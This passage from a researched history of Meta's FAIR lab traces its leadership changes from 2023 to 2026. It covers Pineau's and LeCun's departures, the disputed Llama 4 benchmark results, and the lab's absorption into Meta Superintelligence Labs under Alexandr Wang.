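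Meta's *Celebrating 10 Years of AI Innovation + the Future of AR/VR* describes another job for FAIR. Bosworth called AI that understands a person's surroundings the basis of the next computing platform. Michael Abrash, the chief scientist of Reality Labs, said that his diagram of such a system had always included a box marked "And then a miracle occurs", and that large language models were the miracle. He said they might be able to combine images and sound from a pair of glasses with the wearer's eye and hand movements, and work out what the wearer wants. Someone would first have to take the models to a different level, and Abrash thought FAIR was "the ideal team to do that".

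This is a surprising choice, because Meta had given its generative AI work to another group nine months earlier. Abrash may have meant research on models that handle sight and sound as well as text, which FAIR was doing, and in that case he and LeCun disagreed less than they seemed to. Even so, the lab's leaders were describing it at once as a home for free exploration, a source of ideas for products, and the team that would make smart glasses work.

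### Freedom, openness and many AIs

Pineau listed what FAIR needed for real breakthroughs: bright people, a culture of openness and, "most importantly", the freedom to conduct exploratory research. Bosworth's podcast for the anniversary, Meta's *The Future of AI Research*, had her and LeCun as guests and included the argument that research requires patience because nobody can predict when it will produce results. Mike Schroepfer, the former technology chief, said at the event that Facebook had started the lab because the technology was obviously going to be "commercializable" within years.

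These two accounts of the lab can both be right. A company can pay researchers to choose their own projects because it expects some of the work to be useful. The anniversary posts don't mention that this freedom is worth much less without the chips to carry out a project. Pineau did include resources among the requirements for successful research, and she boasted that few companies could invest as much as Meta. She had been more candid in September, when she explained how leaders from across the business divided those resources up. Readers wouldn't expect an anniversary message to discuss resignations, so that omission proves little, but her claim about freedom is best read alongside the September interview.

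The posts also present openness as a way of being responsible. Pineau says that aiming to share papers, code and models helps the lab set itself the highest standards. The newsroom post adds that scrutiny by other scientists improves the work and builds trust in it. This is convincing for papers and datasets, because people take more care when they know that others will check their work, but less so for a model that can do harm as soon as it is released. Scientists found Galactica's faults within days, but only after Meta had released it to the public, and the company never got LLaMA's weights back. Neither post mentions the Responsible AI team.

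LeCun told the audience at the event that there was "really no commercial downside" to giving the models to others. He said a company that worked in secret would fall behind, because it would have only its own researchers to improve its technology. Some of his colleagues had argued the opposite that summer, before Llama 2's release. Zuckerberg had since told investors that Meta would charge some very large companies for using its models, though he didn't expect much revenue from this soon. Schroepfer sounded less sure that the rest of the industry would follow, and said that everyone seemed to be "closing down" as AI became important to competition.

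Pineau ended by predicting that models which learn how the world works would become common and help AI to reason and plan. "Rather than a single AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks), she expected large and varied populations of AIs on many platforms. This fitted both LeCun's research programme and Meta's recent launch of a range of chatbot characters. The company's message soon changed, as Zuckerberg made general intelligence Meta's goal in January 2024.

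## How the two groups were brought together, 2024 to 2026

Between January 2024 and August 2025, Meta redrew the boundary between FAIR and the teams that built Llama four times.

| Period | FAIR's leaders reported to | Who built Meta's main language models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to January 2024 | Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer | The GenAI group, under Ahmad Al-Dahle |
| January 2024 to May 2025 | Chris Cox, chief product officer | The GenAI group, under Al-Dahle |
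| May to June 2025 | Cox | AGI Foundations, under Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel |
| June to August 2025 | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | AGI Foundations, alongside a new lab for the next models |
| From August 2025 | Wang | TBD Lab, under Wang |

### FAIR joins the product organisation

On 18 January 2024 Zuckerberg said in an Instagram video that the next generation of services would require "full general intelligence". To make faster progress, he moved FAIR out of Reality Labs and into the product organisation. Pineau and LeCun now reported to Cox, as Al-Dahle already did, so one executive below Zuckerberg had authority over both groups for the first time since the split.

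Cox explained the move in a note to staff, quoted at length in Heath's *Inside Meta's big AI reorg*. He wrote that the move would "elevate the importance of AI research" and give Meta a more coherent research plan, with Llama as "the primary launch vehicle for progress towards AGI". FAIR no longer controlled Llama, so the main outlet for the company's research now belonged to another team. Cox also wanted to handle the legal, policy and brand questions raised by new research more consistently. Meta's executives had argued over such questions before each of the first two Llama releases.

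Zuckerberg told Heath that Bosworth had suggested the move, because he and Cox were both spending time coordinating research plans. Zuckerberg didn't expect it to feel very different. FAIR had run fairly independently inside Reality Labs, and he didn't think its leaders had even gone to Bosworth's staff meetings. He also spoke of bringing "our two main research labs" next to each other. The second lab was evidently the GenAI group, which Meta had described a year earlier as a team that would turn other people's research into products.

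Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, described the change as a merger and compared it to Google's combination of its two AI labs. This overstates the change, since FAIR kept its name and leaders. Kahn is more convincing on recruitment. Zuckerberg said that many of the best researchers wanted to work on ambitious problems, and he announced that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Jerome Pesenti, Meta's former head of AI, had dismissed general intelligence as "technobabble".

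Pineau's public remarks suggest that she supported closer ties with the rest of the company, although they don't deal directly with the new reporting line. According to University Affairs' *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*, she spent her last 18 months at Meta on its executive team, after Zuckerberg asked her to help turn the business towards AI, so her new role began at about the time of the move. She drew up a company-wide AI strategy and argued for keeping Meta's research open.

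Three months after the move, Pineau said in Washington AI Network's *Ep. 16* (2024) that FAIR gave its researchers "a lot of freedom to pick what problems to work on". She wanted them to look five or ten years ahead, at problems Meta didn't yet know it had, but she was just as pleased that some of them had helped put an AI model into Meta's Ray-Ban glasses much sooner than the company had expected. FAIR also contributed to Llama without controlling it. Hemmadi noted in *Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta* (2025) that Pineau's teams tried to improve the models' ability to plan and reason.

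### Pineau's exit and Llama 4

Pineau announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May. She told Fortune that the time was right for her personally. She later told University Affairs that she had taken her work as far as she could, and that the changing political climate in the United States had made her want to concentrate on Canada. She didn't blame Meta in either account. LeCun led the lab temporarily while Meta looked for a successor.

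Goldman (2025) noted in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* that the announcement was awkwardly timed, coming days before the GenAI group released Llama 4 over a weekend. Researchers complained that Meta had rushed the models out, disclosed too little about them and possibly inflated their scores. Meta also seemed to be falling behind DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models.

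LeCun later confirmed the complaint about the scores in an interview with the Financial Times. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmark tests, so readers could have thought that one model did well on all of them. LeCun had not worked on Llama 4, though as Meta's chief AI scientist he was well placed to hear about it.

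In *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked Bosworth why Meta still had no leading model. Bosworth replied that a lab needs some people to improve the current model and others to look for entirely new methods. He said Meta had put everything into Llama 3, including the ideas it would have needed later, and had "unwittingly killed the pipeline". By the time of Llama 4, Meta was behind on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and on mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text.

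FAIR was supposed to look for new methods years in advance. LeCun said there had been plenty of new ideas, but the product teams had ignored them and chosen what was safe and proven. He and Bosworth may have meant different ideas. LeCun's research was on systems that learn from video, which was unlikely to produce a better language model in time for Llama 4. Still, by both accounts, Meta had failed to keep its 2023 promise to get its researchers' findings into products more quickly.

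### "A slow death" or "a new beginning"

Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees after Pineau's announcement. One said FAIR had been "dying a slow death", and a former FAIR leader called the January 2024 move a "blow". They said the lab got less compute than the generative AI teams and Meta had steadily shifted resources from open-ended research to products. A researcher who left in 2021 remembered when "you could pitch a project to your manager and just do it", whether in robotics or speech recognition.

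LeCun denied that the lab was dying and called this "more like a new beginning". He argued that because the GenAI group handled the products, FAIR could return to long-term work on what he called advanced machine intelligence, meaning machines that understand the world, reason, plan, and learn as efficiently as animals and people. Meta told Goldman that it remained committed to FAIR and that the two groups worked closely together, but it wouldn't comment on how it divided its compute.

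Some of the critics had left years earlier, so they probably knew the lab of 2025 mainly through former colleagues. Published head counts don't show that the lab was shrinking, either. Bloomberg reported more than 400 researchers in late 2023, Computer Weekly's *Executive interview* gave 500 to 600 people in 2024, and the Financial Times gave around 1,000 employees in 2025, though these figures may not all cover the same kinds of staff. The complaint about compute is more credible, because insiders had been telling reporters the same thing since 2023 and Meta did not deny it.

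Other former employees thought the change was natural or even welcome. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR, described its earlier freedom as a "honeymoon period". Erik Meijer, whose team Meta had laid off in 2022, said it would be great if FAIR disappeared. He thought companies that wanted fundamental research should give universities money without conditions, and that their own labs should work closely with product teams.

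### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Al-Dahle's GenAI group had both trained the models and put them into products. In May 2025 Cox divided it in two. Connor Hayes led AI Products, which ran the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel led AGI Foundations, which built Llama and worked on reasoning, multimedia and voice. Cox wrote that he wanted to give each organisation "more ownership" and make the teams less dependent on each other. FAIR stayed separate, but Axios reported that one of its multimedia teams moved to AGI Foundations.

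Meta replaced this arrangement within weeks. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo, which Goldman obtained and reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (2025). The new organisation brought together "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and added a lab for the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang became chief AI officer as part of a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, the data-labelling company he had run. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg also named 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

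Zuckerberg gave his reasons in September, in an interview reported in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. He said he hadn't felt Meta was on the trajectory it needed to be at the frontier, so he decided to "take a step back and build a new lab". He wanted the smallest group of people who could hold the whole project in their heads, with few managers, no deadlines and more compute per researcher than any other lab. Scientists at FAIR had long wanted more chips and the freedom to follow their own judgement. Zuckerberg was now offering both, but to a new team working on one project.

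LeCun told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg was "really upset" about Llama 4, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the entire GenAI organisation. Zuckerberg's public explanation was milder, but Wang's next reorganisation partly supports LeCun's account.

*Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* (Glover, 2025) describes how Wang divided Meta Superintelligence Labs into four teams in August. He would lead TBD Lab, a small team that trained the largest models. Friedman would run products, and Frenkel and Aparna Ramini would run infrastructure. Wang dissolved AGI Foundations and sent its members to the product, infrastructure and FAIR teams, but apparently not to TBD Lab. The former GenAI group therefore no longer built Meta's main models, but Frenkel kept a senior post, so LeCun's claim about the "entire" group is too strong. Some of the group's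 staff moved to FAIR, where many of Llama 2's developers had started.

FAIR was the fourth team, under Rob Fergus and LeCun, who both reported to Wang. According to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, the lab would continue its long-term work. But Wang also wanted it to be an "innovation engine" that fed its research directly into TBD Lab's training runs. This was a narrower job than the one Pineau had described in 2024, when she wanted researchers to work on problems the company hadn't yet noticed. Wang acknowledged that such changes "can be disruptive", but believed the right structure would help Meta reach superintelligence faster.

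### Publication checks, job cuts and LeCun's departure

The Information later reported that FAIR's researchers had to go through additional reviews before publishing. According to Heise's *FAIR*, which summarised the report, Meta wanted them to spend more time on products and less on publishing results that other companies could use. Some researchers saw this as an intrusion on their freedom, and LeCun was reportedly upset enough to consider leaving. A Meta spokesperson said that research was one of the organisation's main pillars and that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing".

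Both accounts could be true, since a review can delay papers or discourage people from writing them without blocking any. Even a delay would have mattered at FAIR, which had recruited scientists by promising they could publish.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025). The figure covers the whole division, so it doesn't show how many people FAIR lost. In November the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave and start a company. He named it Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, after the research he had described in April as FAIR's new beginning. The company builds on V-JEPA, a design he created at Meta for systems that learn how the physical world works from video and spatial data.

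LeCun gave his fullest account of the break at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, in 2026. According to the French Tech Journal, he said Zuckerberg and Bosworth had supported this research, which Pineau led until she left. Then Zuckerberg created TBD Lab to connect FAIR with the Llama organisation, and the new lab drew FAIR into its short-term objectives. Talk of restricting publications gave LeCun another reason to leave. He insisted he was still on good terms with Zuckerberg and Bosworth.

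LeCun had been more critical in the Financial Times, where he called Wang "young" and "inexperienced", though quick to learn, and said of his new boss's authority, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He also complained that Meta's new recruits all believed in large language models, which he considered a dead end for reaching superintelligence.

LeCun was promoting a company whose purpose depended on Meta having chosen the wrong technology, so his judgement of his former colleagues should be treated with some caution. His claim that FAIR lost independence is more reliable, because it fits Wang's own plan for the lab. By contrast, Bosworth, who stayed at Meta, told Kantrowitz that he loved working with Wang and had learned a lot from him. He thought the disappointment over Llama 4 had led Zuckerberg to treat AI as "foundational to the entire company" and to find the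 compute and researchers it needed.

### Muse and the lab in 2026

A year after Wang's arrival, Meta had a new model called Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called it the company's most credible AI model yet. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026 and said it was competitive on leading benchmarks at a lower cost than its rivals. Bosworth acknowledged that Meta's developers also used models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

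Meta appears not to have released the weights of the Muse models. The French Tech Journal wrote in 2026 that the company had "clammed up" and that Chinese labs now led in open models. Meta's website lists Muse as a product and open source in a separate section. Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* still said in June that Meta was pursuing an open-source strategy, but this may refer to its other models. Wang's team had already considered making its new model closed in the summer of 2025, according to Glover. Of the three leaders known to have argued for Llama 2's open release, only Bosworth was still at Meta.

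In June 2026 Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a company that makes security tools for AI systems. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, became vice president of AI research at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Chow (2026) reported in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* that Song saw AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, as the next frontier.

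Despite that headline, Fergus heads FAIR, not Song. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), Song and her co-founder Bo Li would report to Friedman, while the third founder, Sanmi Koyejo, would report to Fergus. The roles are easy to confuse because Pineau was also vice president of AI research when she led the lab.

Cox was still chief product officer in November 2025, but Wang had taken over his authority over FAIR and the language models. Al-Dahle had co-led AGI Foundations until Wang dissolved it, and Glover did not list him among the leaders of the four teams that followed. Zuckerberg also became more closely involved. In April 2026 Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said he had moved his desk into the AI lab and was "coding all day long" (Semafor, *Zuckerberg has ‘moved his desk’ to the AI lab, Meta president says*, 2026). Meta also kept recruiting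 from its rivals, hiring Luke Metz, a prominent OpenAI researcher, in August (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026).

FAIR still had a public presence in 2026. Meta's website continued to offer research papers and code, and in July the company published *Reimagining Independence*, an article about the University of Pittsburgh's use of two families of Meta's open models, SAM and DINO, in robots that assist people. SAM picks out objects in images, and DINO learns to interpret images without human labels. Both came from FAIR's computer vision research.
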